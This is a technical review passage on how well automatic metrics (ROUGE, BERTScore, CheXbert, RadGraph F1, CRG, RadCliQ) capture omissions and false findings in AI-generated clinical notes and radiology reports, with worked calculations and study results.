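Generic impressions also read well. Two radiologists compared the original system's summaries of 50 reports with those from a system trained with both rewards. They found the original more fluent in 33% of comparisons and less fluent in 7%, but they preferred the newer system for factual correctness and completeness in 31% of comparisons and the original in 14%.

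### Simple metrics and doctors' judgments

Overlap metrics do better on consultation notes than the allergy example suggests. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis et al., 2022), five family doctors listened to 57 mock consultations. For each consultation, they corrected five notes, four from summarization models and one by the consulting doctor, and listed every incorrect statement and omission. The generated notes averaged 3.9 incorrect statements and 6.6 omissions, compared with 1.3 and 3.9 in the human notes.

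The table gives Spearman correlations between the metrics and the doctors' work, with signs set so that higher is better. *Levenshtein distance* is the number of characters you must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. The concept metric extracts medical terms from both notes and compares them.

| Measure | Time to correct the note | Incorrect statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
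| Levenshtein distance | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| BERTScore | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Medical concepts | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Number of sentences in the note | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.18 |

Levenshtein distance, which uses no medical knowledge, predicted correction time better than BERTScore did. BLEU tracked omissions better than the metric based on medical concepts. But the number of sentences in a note predicted correction time and incorrect statements better than ROUGE-L or BLEU did.

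The last two columns also overstate how well the metrics would work in practice. They average over three references, one of which is the doctor's corrected version of the note being evaluated. A developer would not normally have that version. When it was the only reference, ROUGE-L's correlation with correction time rose from 0.38 to 0.65. When the only reference was the notes the doctors took while listening, the correlation fell to 0.29.

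Ben Abacha, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation*, separated the two kinds of error more clearly. Medically trained annotators listed the facts in each text, from which the researchers computed

$$\text{omission rate}=\frac{\text{omitted facts}}{\text{facts in the reference}}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{invented facts}}{\text{facts in the summary}}.$$

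The next table shows each metric's Pearson correlation with these rates for 54 long notes and 400 short note sections. A good metric's score falls as errors increase, so the ideal correlation is −1. ROUGE-1 counts shared individual words, and MedBARTScore uses a language model's probabilities, with double weight on medical words.

| Metric | Long notes: omissions | Long notes: inventions | Short sections: omissions | Short sections: inventions |
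|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 recall | −0.84 | −0.39 | −0.60 | 0.02 |
| ROUGE-1 precision | −0.46 | −0.73 | 0.06 | −0.16 |
| BERTScore recall | −0.85 | −0.37 | −0.71 | 0.02 |
| MedBARTScore | −0.42 | −0.67 | −0.27 | −0.46 |

On long notes, ROUGE-1 recall, the share of the reference's words that reappear in the summary, tracks omissions almost perfectly, as well as BERTScore does. It barely detects inventions in the short sections, because adding a false sentence removes none of the reference's words. The results for long notes may be too favourable, since some references in that collection began as drafts from summarization models. On four larger sets of note sections, annotated differently, ROUGE-1 recall correlated with omissions at only −0.15 to −0.21.

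These correlations are consistent with the allergy example. A note that omits ten facts shares fewer words with the reference than one that omits two, so word overlap can estimate how much is missing, but not which facts. Doubling the weight of medical words hardly helps, because "pneumonia" and "penicillin" both get the extra weight. When Ben Abacha and colleagues made that change to BERTScore's precision, its average correlation with omissions moved from −0.31 to −0.33.

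### How often current notes contain errors

The notes in those studies came from older summarization models. In three newer studies, doctors reviewed text from large language models or a commercial scribe.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to generate 450 notes in 18 experiments of 25 consultations each. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and every sentence of the transcript against the note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

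*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) covers real visits at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Physicians there rated 356 drafts by an AI scribe, scoring each error from 0 to 5 for potential harm. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) covers GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits.

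| Study | Omissions | Unsupported statements | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 3.45% of 49,590 transcript sentences | 1.47% of 12,999 note sentences | 16.7% of omissions, 44% of unsupported statements |
| Taylor and colleagues | 18% of notes | 11.5% of notes | 11% of omissions, 22% of unsupported statements (rated 4 or 5) |
| Kornblith | 47% of summaries | 42% of summaries | Three errors with potential for permanent harm or worse |

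*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summarization, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Much of this spread comes from differences in units. A rate per sentence looks far lower than a rate per note because a note has many sentences. The checklist also cites a review of 30 medical summarization studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

Asgari and colleagues report omissions as a share of transcript sentences and unsupported statements as a share of note sentences, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Per note, they come to about 3.8 omissions and 0.4 unsupported statements. An unsupported statement was more likely to be major than an omission, and Asgari and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. That is true of a single error, but the doctors found 286 major omissions and only 84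 major unsupported statements, so most major errors were omissions. Taylor and colleagues' study found closer numbers, with seven serious omissions and nine serious unsupported statements. The physicians in that study judged drafts of their own visits from memory, usually a few hours later, so they may have missed some omissions.

The instructions given to the model strongly affect how much its summaries omit. When Asgari and colleagues revised one prompt to ask for every important negative finding, among other things, major omissions fell from 24 to 10 across 25 notes. In another series of revisions, major omissions fell from 61 to 0. The researchers worked for a company that develops such software, and they revised their prompts on the same consultations they used for testing, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones.

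Overall quality ratings can hide these errors. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes. The scribe's notes scored 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' 34.6, because the scribe's were better organized and more thorough, though slightly less accurate. But in a larger comparison of 11 scribes with 18 clinicians, reported in epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026), the scribes scored lower in all five simulated visits, by as much as 23 points out of 50.

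### Checking a summary against its source

Since the source is available, a program can look for errors without any reference. There are several ways to do this.

An *entailment* check splits the summary into single claims and uses a model to test whether the source implies each one, contradicts it or does neither. A *question-answering* check turns the claims into questions, such as "What is the patient allergic to?", and compares the answers found in the source with those found in the summary. A *fact-list* check searches the summary for each item on a list of what it should contain, such as diagnoses, medicines and allergies.

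A check that starts from the summary can find only what is wrong with the claims already there. It measures

$$\text{support}=\frac{\text{summary claims that the source supports}}{\text{all summary claims}}.$$

The discharge summary without the allergy gets 100% support, and so would a summary that read only "She went home." To find omissions, the check has to run in the other direction:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{needed source facts that the summary contains}}{\text{all needed source facts}}.$$

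If the example has seven needed facts (pneumonia, antibiotics, improvement, going home, stable condition, allergy and follow-up), coverage is 6/7, or 86%.

Checking for omissions takes more work. In Asgari and colleagues' data, an average transcript has 110 sentences and an average note has 29, and most of the transcript doesn't belong in the note. Clinicians disagree about what does, because some record nearly everything and others only the essentials. In Moramarco and colleagues' study, doctors' agreement was 0.54 on the number of incorrect statements and 0.37 on the number of omissions, where 1 is perfect.

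A clinician's note can serve as the reference for what a generated note should contain. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) uses entailment between the claims in the two notes and prioritizes recall, partly because reviewers find omissions hard to spot. But therapists' notes also contain things nobody said aloud, such as measurements and observations of the patient. It would be unfair to count these as omissions by a scribe that has only the conversation.

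In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested how well language-model judges catch errors when checking a note against its source transcript. They gave the judges a transcript and two versions of a note, one clean and one with a planted error, and measured how often the flawed version scored lower, which would happen half the time by guessing. Across eight designs, the judges succeeded in 79% to 94% of cases when the error was added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. When judges saw only one note, no design flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than perfect ones. The better of two remedies detected 36.9% of the flawed notes, with 6.2% false alarms.

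An unsupported statement can be hard to catch if its words appear in the source. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one consultation, a clinician suggests a thumb splint and then chooses a wrist brace instead, but a scribe recorded the splint as applied. A program that only searched the transcript for "thumb splint" would find it. To catch the error, an entailment check has to recognize that the clinician chose the brace instead.

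The source of a summary may itself be wrong. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), researchers had an interpreter make 20 errors in simulated visits, and two AI scribes repeated 11 and 12 of them in their notes. A note that repeats such an error matches the interpreter's words, so it would pass a check against that part of the transcript.

### When every fact counts equally

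Most of these measures give each fact the same weight. If there are 40 facts worth recording about a patient, a note that omits only a penicillin allergy has 97.5% coverage, so it scores higher than a note that omits five trivial details, which has 87.5%.

Weighting all errors equally also makes the total depend mainly on minor ones. In Asgari and colleagues' data, 83% of omissions were minor, so even a metric that tracked the number of omissions perfectly would mostly reflect minor ones.

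Averaging over patients makes a missing rare fact even harder to notice, as label accuracy does with chest X-ray reports. If 100 of 1,000 patients have a drug allergy and each patient has 40 needed facts, a program that leaves out only the allergies covers 39,900 of the 40,000 facts, or 99.75%, but its sensitivity for allergies is zero.

An evaluator can report that sensitivity separately or weight the allergy by severity. Both remedies require someone to recognize that the fact is important. This is easy for allergies, which every doctor expects to find in a discharge summary, but harder for the serious omissions in Taylor and colleagues' study. One draft left out a CT scan that the physician had discussed, and another left out a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue.

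## Scoring extracted findings when most of them are negative

Leaving out an allergy or an enlarged heart barely lowers an overlap score. The obvious fix is to extract the findings from the generated and reference texts and compare them, as the F1 scores and label accuracies in earlier sections do. The best-known extractors for chest X-ray reports either fill in a fixed list of conditions or turn the report into a graph of medical terms.

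### Filling in a list of 14 labels

The usual list of findings comes from *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019), which released 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Irvin and colleagues chose 14 labels for their clinical relevance and for how often they occur in reports. Twelve are abnormalities, and the other two are "Support Devices" and "No Finding".

Their extractor, also called CheXpert, follows hand-written rules. It searches the report for phrases that radiologists listed for each condition, then uses the grammar of the sentence to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. The program has to check for "cannot exclude" before it checks for "exclude", or it would classify "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as negative. Finally, it combines the mentions of each condition into one label. One positive mention makes the label positive, and a condition that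 the report never mentions stays blank. "No Finding" is positive if no abnormality is positive or uncertain.

One sample report describes a diffuse lung pattern that could be an infection or chronic scarring, along with worn vertebrae and old rib fractures. The program marks lung opacity and fracture as positive and pneumonia as uncertain. It gives the worn vertebrae no label, and it gives the old fractures the same label it would give fresh ones.

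Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *CheXbert*, replaced the rules with a neural network trained first on CheXpert's output and then on 1,000 reports that radiologists had labeled by hand. On reports from another hospital, CheXbert averaged an F1 of 0.798, against 0.743 for CheXpert and 0.805 for a radiologist. It correctly recognized "mildly enlarged heart" as an enlarged heart, which CheXpert had missed. Some of the studies that Tran and colleagues reviewed use CheXpert and others use CheXbert, which makes their scores harder to compare.

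In *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022) followed a common practice of computing F1 on five labels: atelectasis, enlarged heart, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion. This set excludes pneumothorax. Their best system scored 62.2 out of 100 on the five labels and 56.0 on all abnormalities.

### Turning a report into a graph

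*RadGraph* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) extracts entities and relations from a report instead of using a fixed list. Radiologists annotated 500 reports, and a model was trained to do the same. Each relevant term becomes an *entity* of one of four types: anatomy, or an observation that is definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. Three types of *relation* connect the entities: an observation can be located at a body part, a term can modify another, and one observation can suggest another.

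RadGraph F1 measures how much two such graphs overlap. In the simplest version, described by Delbrouck and colleagues, an entity matches if both its wording and its type are the same. If *V* and *V′* are the sets of entities in the reference and the candidate, then

$$F_1=\frac{2\,|V\cap V'|}{|V|+|V'|}.$$

A stricter version also requires matching relations. One system's score fell from 23.0 to 15.3 under this version, so two papers that report "RadGraph F1" may have measured different things.

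### One report pair, scored both ways

The two reports below are the constant report and the correct paraphrase from the first section, for the patient with an enlarged heart and over-inflated lungs. The scores come from applying the two labeling schemes by hand, so they don't reflect any mistakes the extractors would make.

| | Constant report (wrong) | Paraphrase (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive labels (reference: enlarged heart) | No Finding | Enlarged heart |
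| Agreement on the 14 labels | 12/14 = 0.86 | 14/14 = 1.00 |
| F1 on the labels | 0 | 1.00 |
| Matching RadGraph entities (reference has 11) | 6 of 10 | 3 of 9 |
| RadGraph F1, entities only | 0.57 | 0.30 |

Label F1 ranks the reports correctly, but RadGraph F1 still scores the wrong one higher. The constant report's six matches are four anatomical terms ("cardiac", "silhouette", "lungs" and "pleural") and two absent conditions. RadGraph F1 doesn't match "cardiomegaly" to an enlarged cardiac silhouette, although they mean the same thing. Counting relations doesn't help the paraphrase, since none of its relations match the reference.

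The result is less perverse when the reference is mostly abnormal. In an example from Delbrouck and colleagues, a patient had worsening edema and fluid around both lungs, but the system wrote only that there was no significant change, and its report scored zero.

Larger tests also show that RadGraph F1 depends on wording. *CTest-Metric* (Sharma, Bejar and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rephrase CT reports from seven generators while preserving their meaning. RadGraph F1 changed by between −42% and +69%, depending on the generator.

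### What the extracted findings leave out

The fixed list has no label for over-inflated lungs, so a report that mentioned only the enlarged heart would also get a label F1 of 1.00. If this patient's heart had been normal, CheXpert's rules would have marked the radiologist's report "No Finding", and the constant report would have matched it on all 14 labels.

A longer label list reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation* (2025) uses 55 labels and still puts rare findings under "Other". RadGraph can represent a finding that isn't on any list if the extractor recognizes the term.

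Labels also omit size, severity and location, so a tiny pneumothorax and one that has collapsed a lung get the same label. RadGraph records words such as "small" and "left", but it gives them no more weight than any other word, so a report that says "large" instead of "small" loses one match.

Scoring can also discard pertinent negatives. In *From Sampled Evidence to Radiology Reports*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) count a positive label as one and everything else as zero. "No pneumothorax", "possible pneumothorax" and no mention of pneumothorax therefore all count as zero, although a doctor would respond differently to each.

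Extraction errors affect rare conditions most. CheXbert's F1 is 0.940 for atelectasis but only 0.534 for miscellaneous pleural abnormalities, a category that is positive in about 1% of the Stanford reports. If 10 of 1,000 reports describe an abnormality and the extractor wrongly marks 1% of the others as positive, about half of its positive labels are false.

Newer extractors are more accurate. In *Ran Score* (2026), a language model tuned for the task had a macro F1 15.7 percentage points higher than CheXbert's on comparable labels. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes another replacement, which its developers built because CheXbert performed inconsistently on their data.

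RadGraph's extractor reached an F1 of 0.94 for entities and 0.82 for relations on reports from the hospital it was trained on. On reports from another hospital, it reached 0.91 and 0.73. An exact copy of the reference report still scores 1.0, because the extractor makes the same mistakes in both texts. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* concludes that even a perfectly faithful report would score well below 1.0, but this is true only of reworded reports.

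### An accuracy of 0.807 for calling every scan normal

Even a perfect extractor would leave the problem of class imbalance. Hamamci, Er and colleagues (2025), in *CRG Score*, tested four CT report generators on CT-RATE. With 18 labels for each of 3,039 images, there are 54,702 labels, of which 10,535 are positive and 44,167 negative. A program that calls every scan normal is right about all the negative ones, so its accuracy is

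$$\frac{44{,}167}{54{,}702}=0.807.$$

The table compares this program with the four generators and with an *exhaustive report* that lists all 18 abnormalities for every patient. All figures follow from the published counts.

| Output | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything normal | 0.807 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Everything abnormal | 0.193 | 1 | 0 | 0.323 |
| RadFM | 0.785 | 0.052 | 0.960 | 0.086 |
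| Merlin | 0.786 | 0.143 | 0.939 | 0.204 |
| CT2Rep | 0.803 | 0.148 | 0.959 | 0.225 |
| CT-CHAT | 0.792 | 0.211 | 0.930 | 0.281 |

Calling everything normal gives higher accuracy than any of the four generators. (Hamamci and colleagues report 0.812 for CT2Rep, which would put it ahead, but their counts give 0.803. The other reported accuracies differ from the values calculated from the counts by about 0.001.) CT-CHAT finds the most abnormalities but is less accurate than CT2Rep, because it makes 663 more correct findings but also raises 1,277 more false alarms.

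Scores based on probabilities can hide the same fault. *MIRROR* (2026) describes a classifier for 14 chest X-ray labels that had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.729 but never reported 11 of the labels at its usual cutoff. The area depends only on how the classifier ranks the patients, so it can be well above 0.5 even if every probability is below the cutoff.

### Micro and macro F1 on rare findings

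F1 ignores true negatives, but it can reward reporting too many findings. In the table, the exhaustive report has a higher micro F1 than any of the four generators.

A short derivation explains why. If a system reports an abnormality in *R* patients and *A* patients have it, then

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{R+A}.$$

Suppose the system now reports it in one more patient, who has it with probability *p*. On average this adds 2*p* to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises when

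$$p>\frac{F_1}{2}.$$

The worse a system is at recognizing an abnormality, the less evidence it needs for reporting that abnormality to raise its F1 score. At an F1 of 0.10, a probability above 5% is enough.

With macro averaging, reporting an abnormality raises the expected score when its probability is above half of that abnormality's own F1. With micro averaging, the threshold for every abnormality is half the pooled F1. Suppose a rare abnormality has an F1 of 0.10 in a system whose micro F1 is 0.50, and a patient has a 10% chance of having it. Reporting it raises expected macro F1, for which the threshold is 5%, but lowers expected micro F1, for which the threshold is 25%. Macro F1 therefore encourages systems to report rare findings more often, which also produces more false alarms.

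Zhao and colleagues measured the conflict between macro and micro F1 with 13 versions of report generators. They sampled 32 reports per X-ray and counted a finding as present if enough of the 32 mentioned it. They set the required number of mentions to maximize either macro or micro F1 on a development set. On IU X-ray, choosing by macro instead of micro F1 raised macro F1 by 0.043 on average and lowered micro F1 by 0.142. On MIMIC-CXR, macro F1 rose by 0.017 and micro F1 fell by 0.028. The sampled reports were the same each time, so these differences came only from the choice of which average to maximize.

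CT-CHAT's published F1 is 0.184, but the pooled counts give a micro-averaged F1 of 0.281. The published figure is presumably a macro average, since it is close to the macro F1 of 0.189 that Maye-Lasserre and colleagues measured. If so, CT-CHAT is worse at rare findings than the micro average suggests, which fits its low recall on them.

Systems with similar F1 scores can also make very different errors. In *Supplementary Material of OraPO*, Chen, Yu and colleagues compare their system with MLRG on MIMIC-CXR and report a micro F1 of 0.481 for OraPO and 0.505 for MLRG. For every 100 real findings, OraPO catches 81 and raises 156 false alarms, while MLRG catches 47 and raises 38. OraPO is the better choice only if a miss is at least 3.4 times as harmful as a false alarm, and F1 doesn't measure how harmful each error is.

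### Giving both extremes the same score

Hamamci and colleagues designed the CRG score so that neither extreme would pay. A system earns $w_{TP}$ points for each abnormality it finds, and loses $w_{FN}$ for each miss and $w_{FP}$ for each false alarm:

$$s=w_{TP}\,TP-w_{FN}\,FN-w_{FP}\,FP.$$

Let *T* be the number of labels and *A* the number of positive ones. A report that mentions no abnormalities misses all *A*. An exhaustive report finds all *A* but raises *T* − *A* false alarms. Setting their scores equal gives

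$$-A\,w_{FN}=A\,w_{TP}-(T-A)\,w_{FP}, \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{w_{TP}+w_{FN}}{w_{FP}}=\frac{T-A}{A}.$$

This fixes only the sum of two weights. Hamamci and colleagues also assume that finding an abnormality earns as much as missing it costs, and they set the cost of a false alarm to 1. Then

$$w_{TP}=w_{FN}=w=\frac{T-A}{2A}.$$

A perfect system scores $S_{max}=A\,w=(T-A)/2$. The final score is

$$\text{CRG}=\frac{S_{max}}{2S_{max}-s}.$$

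A perfect system gets 1. At both extremes *s* is $-S_{max}$, so both get 1/3.

For CT-RATE, *w* is 44,167/21,070, or 2.096, and $S_{max}$ is 22,083.5. CT-CHAT found 2,224 abnormalities, missed 8,311 and raised 3,081 false alarms, so

$$s=2.096\,(2{,}224-8{,}311)-3{,}081\approx-15{,}841,$$

$$\text{CRG}=\frac{22{,}083.5}{44{,}167+15{,}841}=0.368.$$

This matches the published score. The other three generators score between 0.335 and 0.359, and CRG correctly ranks all four narrowly above the two trivial reports.

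### CRG as a rescaled balanced accuracy

The formula simplifies to a more familiar quantity. (Hamamci and colleagues do not give this step, but it follows from their definitions.) Write *Se* for the pooled sensitivity, *Sp* for the pooled specificity and *N* for the number of negative labels, *T* − *A*. Then *TP* = *A·Se*, *FN* = *A*(1 − *Se*) and *FP* = *N*(1 − *Sp*). Because *wA* = *N*/2,

$$s=\frac N2\,(2Se-1)-N(1-Sp)=N\left(Se+Sp-\tfrac32\right).$$

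Substituting this and $S_{max}=N/2$ into the definition of CRG gives

$$\text{CRG}=\frac{N/2}{N-N\left(Se+Sp-\tfrac32\right)}=\frac{1}{5-2(Se+Sp)}.$$

For CT-CHAT, *Se* + *Sp* is 0.211 + 0.930 = 1.141, which again gives 0.368.

CRG always ranks systems in the same order as *balanced accuracy*, the mean of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a program ignores the scans and reports each abnormality at random with probability *q*. Its expected sensitivity is *q* and its expected specificity is 1 − *q*. These add up to 1 for any *q*, so the program also scores about 1/3 on CRG.

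CRG rises unevenly with balanced accuracy. Raising balanced accuracy from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.05 to CRG, while raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 adds 0.29. This is partly why the four generators' scores look so similar.

*NV-Reason-CT* (2026) still uses CRG, along with macro F1, as a main clinical measure. Sharma and colleagues found that CRG hardly changed when a report was reworded but correlated negatively with expert ratings. However, they computed it separately for each patient, and it is meant for a whole test set. A patient with no abnormalities has *A* = 0, so *w* is undefined.

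### Pooled labels and equal harms

Changing an answer from "absent" to "present" gains 2*w* points if the abnormality is there and loses 1 if it isn't. Reporting therefore pays when

$$p>\frac{1}{1+2w}=\frac AT.$$

The threshold is the share of labels that are positive, which is 19% in CT-RATE, so a miss in effect counts as much as 4.2 false alarms. This is closer to medical priorities than label accuracy, which weights the two errors equally, but the ratio is based on how common positive labels are, not on how much harm each error does. With the label rates that Liu and colleagues found, a miss would count as much as five false alarms in MIMIC-CXR and 17.5 in IU X-ray, even for the same patient with the same disease.

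Pooling also lets a program that ignores the image score above 1/3 by reporting only common abnormalities. Reporting everything, nothing or a random selection at the same rate for each abnormality still scores 1/3. In the CheXpert training data, lung opacity is positive in 49% of examinations, pleural effusion in 40%, edema in 26% and atelectasis in 16%. The other eight abnormalities range from 1% to 12%. A fixed report that lists only those four common abnormalities for every patient has a pooled sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.74, counting uncertain labels as negative. Its CRG is 0.49, although it misses every pneumothorax and every fracture.

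Each positive label carries the same weight in CRG, so an abnormality with few cases has little influence on the total. Pericardial effusion accounts for about 2% of the abnormalities in CT-RATE. A system that never reported it but was otherwise perfect would have a CRG of 0.96.

An evaluator can keep a fixed report, one that is the same for every patient, from scoring well by computing sensitivity and specificity separately for each abnormality and then averaging. A fixed report has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0 for the abnormalities it lists, and the reverse for the rest, so its balanced accuracy is exactly 0.5 on every label. This method gives rare abnormalities as much weight as common ones, but their scores are noisy. With only ten positive cases, a single miss lowers the sensitivity for that abnormality by 0.1.

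Averaging by abnormality still doesn't account for how much harm an error could do. Hamamci and colleagues suggest adding finer labels for type, location or severity, but these wouldn't weight errors by harm either. CT-RATE's 18 labels include calcified artery walls and medical devices as well as pericardial effusion, which can compress the heart. A system that misses half the pericardial effusions gets the same average as one that misses half the calcified arteries.

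## How closely metrics agree with radiologists' error counts

Every metric described so far has a known flaw. To find out how much these flaws matter in practice, researchers have radiologists count the errors in a set of candidate reports, then check whether each metric gives higher scores to the reports with fewer errors.

### Kendall's tau

The usual measure of agreement is *Kendall's tau*, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Take four invented reports:

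| Report | Errors counted by a radiologist | Metric's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.62 |
| B | 1 | 0.48 |
| C | 2 | 0.55 |
| D | 4 | 0.30 |

Four reports make six pairs. In five of them, the report with fewer errors has the higher score. The exception is B and C. With $n_c$ pairs in the right order and $n_d$ in the wrong one,

$$\tau=\frac{n_c-n_d}{n_c+n_d}=\frac{5-1}{6}=0.67.$$

Perfect agreement gives 1, a reversed ranking −1, and random scores about 0. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, so a tau of 0.5 means 75%. Error counts often tie, so most studies use a variant, tau-b. If $t_s$ pairs tie only on the score and $t_e$ only on the error count,

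$$\tau_b=\frac{n_c-n_d}{\sqrt{(n_c+n_d+t_s)(n_c+n_d+t_e)}}.$$

Tau reflects only the number of errors. If B's one error is a missed pneumothorax and C's two are trivial, a doctor would prefer C. The metric also ranks C higher, but doing so lowers its tau from 1 to 0.67.

### ReXVal, the usual test set

The best-known error counts are in PhysioNet's *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, from a study by Yu and colleagues (2023). The dataset covers 50 examinations from MIMIC-CXR. Each has the radiologist's impression as the reference and four candidate reports to compare with it. Six radiologists counted the errors in all 200 candidates and judged whether each error was clinically significant. They sorted the errors into six categories: a false finding, an omitted finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier image that the reference doesn't make,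 and an omitted comparison.

The candidates are impressions that radiologists wrote about other patients. For each examination, Yu and colleagues searched about 185,000 reports for the one that scored highest against the reference on each of four metrics: BLEU, BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and a similarity based on CheXbert. They wanted candidates close enough to the reference for radiologists to pinpoint the errors. One reference describes low lung volumes and atelectasis at both lung bases. The candidate with the highest BERTScore mentions both findings, and the one with the highest RadGraph F1 leaves out the atelectasis.

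In the first version of the study, from 2022, tau for the total number of errors was 0.50 for BERTScore and 0.46 for each of the other three metrics. The published confidence intervals extend only 0.003 on either side, which is far too narrow for 50 patients. That is about the width expected for the average of the study's 1,000 resamples, not tau itself. The order of the four metrics is therefore not settled, and Tran and colleagues name RadGraph F1 as the strongest single metric.

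The metrics differ more clearly in the types of error. Candidates chosen by BLEU averaged 0.81 false findings each, compared with 0.48 for BERTScore and 0.43 for RadGraph F1. Candidates chosen by CheXbert had about twice as many wrong locations as those chosen by BLEU (0.23 against 0.11), as expected, since CheXbert's labels don't include location.

Yu and colleagues then combined BLEU and RadGraph F1 into a composite metric, *RadCliQ*, by fitting a linear regression to the error counts:

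$$\text{predicted errors}=1.642-0.559\,z_{\text{BLEU}}-0.526\,z_{\text{RadGraph}}.$$

Each *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the report's score exceeds the average. An average report has 1.64 predicted errors, and a report one standard deviation above average on both has 0.56, so lower values are better. RadCliQ reached a tau of 0.52, slightly above BERTScore, but on the same 200 reports used to set its weights. A later version also includes BERTScore and the CheXbert similarity.

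### A strong result for ROUGE-L and a weak one for RadCliQ

Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026) recomputed these correlations in *CRIMSON* while validating a new metric. They counted only significant errors and analyzed the four groups of candidates separately, so each tau below is based on 50 reports, each about a different patient.

| Metric | Candidates chosen by CheXbert | Chosen by BERTScore | Chosen by RadGraph F1 | Chosen by BLEU |
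|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| BERTScore | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| BLEU | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| CheXbert | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| RadCliQ | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

ROUGE-L, a plain word-overlap metric, agrees with radiologists' error counts more closely than CheXbert and BERTScore do in every column. In the last column, ROUGE-L's confidence interval (0.52 to 0.79) doesn't overlap with CheXbert's (0.05 to 0.40). A report with more errors usually shares fewer words with the reference, as with the consultation notes in an earlier section, but a wrong location, severity or comparison doesn't change CheXbert's labels.

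RadCliQ's low figures are harder to explain. It is built partly from RadGraph F1 and BERTScore, yet it falls below both in every column, and far below its original 0.52. Baharoon and colleagues give no reason. Splitting the candidates into groups of 50 can't fully explain the low figures, because the candidates were split the same way for the other metrics.

The software may have caused the discrepancy. Baharoon and colleagues computed RadCliQ with the library described in *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). *RadEval* warns that such composite scores are hard to replicate, and it treats high RadCliQ values as good. The library's current page, PyPI's *RadEval*, treats low values as good and recommends a minus sign as the "safe" way to reverse the scale. A minus sign changes the direction of tau but not its size. Some comparisons of report generators instead publish 1/RadCliQ, which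 can scramble the order. The regression can predict fewer than zero errors for a very close match, and a value of −0.1 then becomes −10, the worst score in the set, while 0.1 becomes 10. ReXVal consists of close matches, so this would affect it more than most data. This explanation is a guess, and the cause remains unknown.

### Comparing reports on the same X-ray

ROUGE-L's strong result may partly reflect how hard some patients are to describe. Their reports are longer, so a candidate report has more chances to be wrong and is also less likely to match the wording. Any metric that tracks difficulty will therefore also seem to track errors. Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) found in *RadRef* that report length alone has a tau of 0.546 with ReXVal's error counts, about the same as ROUGE-L in two of the columns above.

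Comparing only candidate reports for the same X-ray removed this effect. Tau against the count of false and omitted findings was then 0.40 for GREEN, 0.28 for RadGraph F1, 0.15 for CheXbert, 0.13 for BERTScore, 0.00 for ROUGE-L and −0.09 for BLEU-4. Pooling the patients again raised the share of pairs that BLEU-4 ranks correctly from 45% to 71%.

A developer comparing two generators runs both on the same patients, so the same-X-ray figures are closer to what the developer needs. These figures are somewhat unfair to BLEU, because one of the four candidates was chosen for having the highest BLEU score among 185,000 reports, and BLEU is likely to overrate a report chosen that way. Xu and colleagues' own test set avoids this problem because three report generators wrote the candidates. On that set, BLEU's tau within the same examination was 0.15 in the right direction, which is weak but better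 than chance.

### How a high tau can hide a missed pneumothorax

Even a reliable tau of 0.6 would be weak evidence of how well a metric handles rare findings, partly because the sample would include so few of them. If a finding occurs in 2% of patients, a random sample of 50 contains one such patient on average and has a 36% chance ($0.98^{50}$) of containing none.

A single case also has little effect. Suppose a metric ranks 49 of 50 reports perfectly but gives its highest score to the worst report, which misses a pneumothorax. This puts 49 of the 1,225 pairs in the wrong order, and

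$$\tau=1-\frac{2\times 49}{1225}=0.92.$$

If a report's only error is a missed pneumothorax, the report is not the worst by error count, so overlooking that error lowers the metric's agreement with radiologists' counts less. ReXVal separates significant from insignificant errors, but this helps only a little because a missed pneumothorax and a missed small nodule can each count as one significant error.

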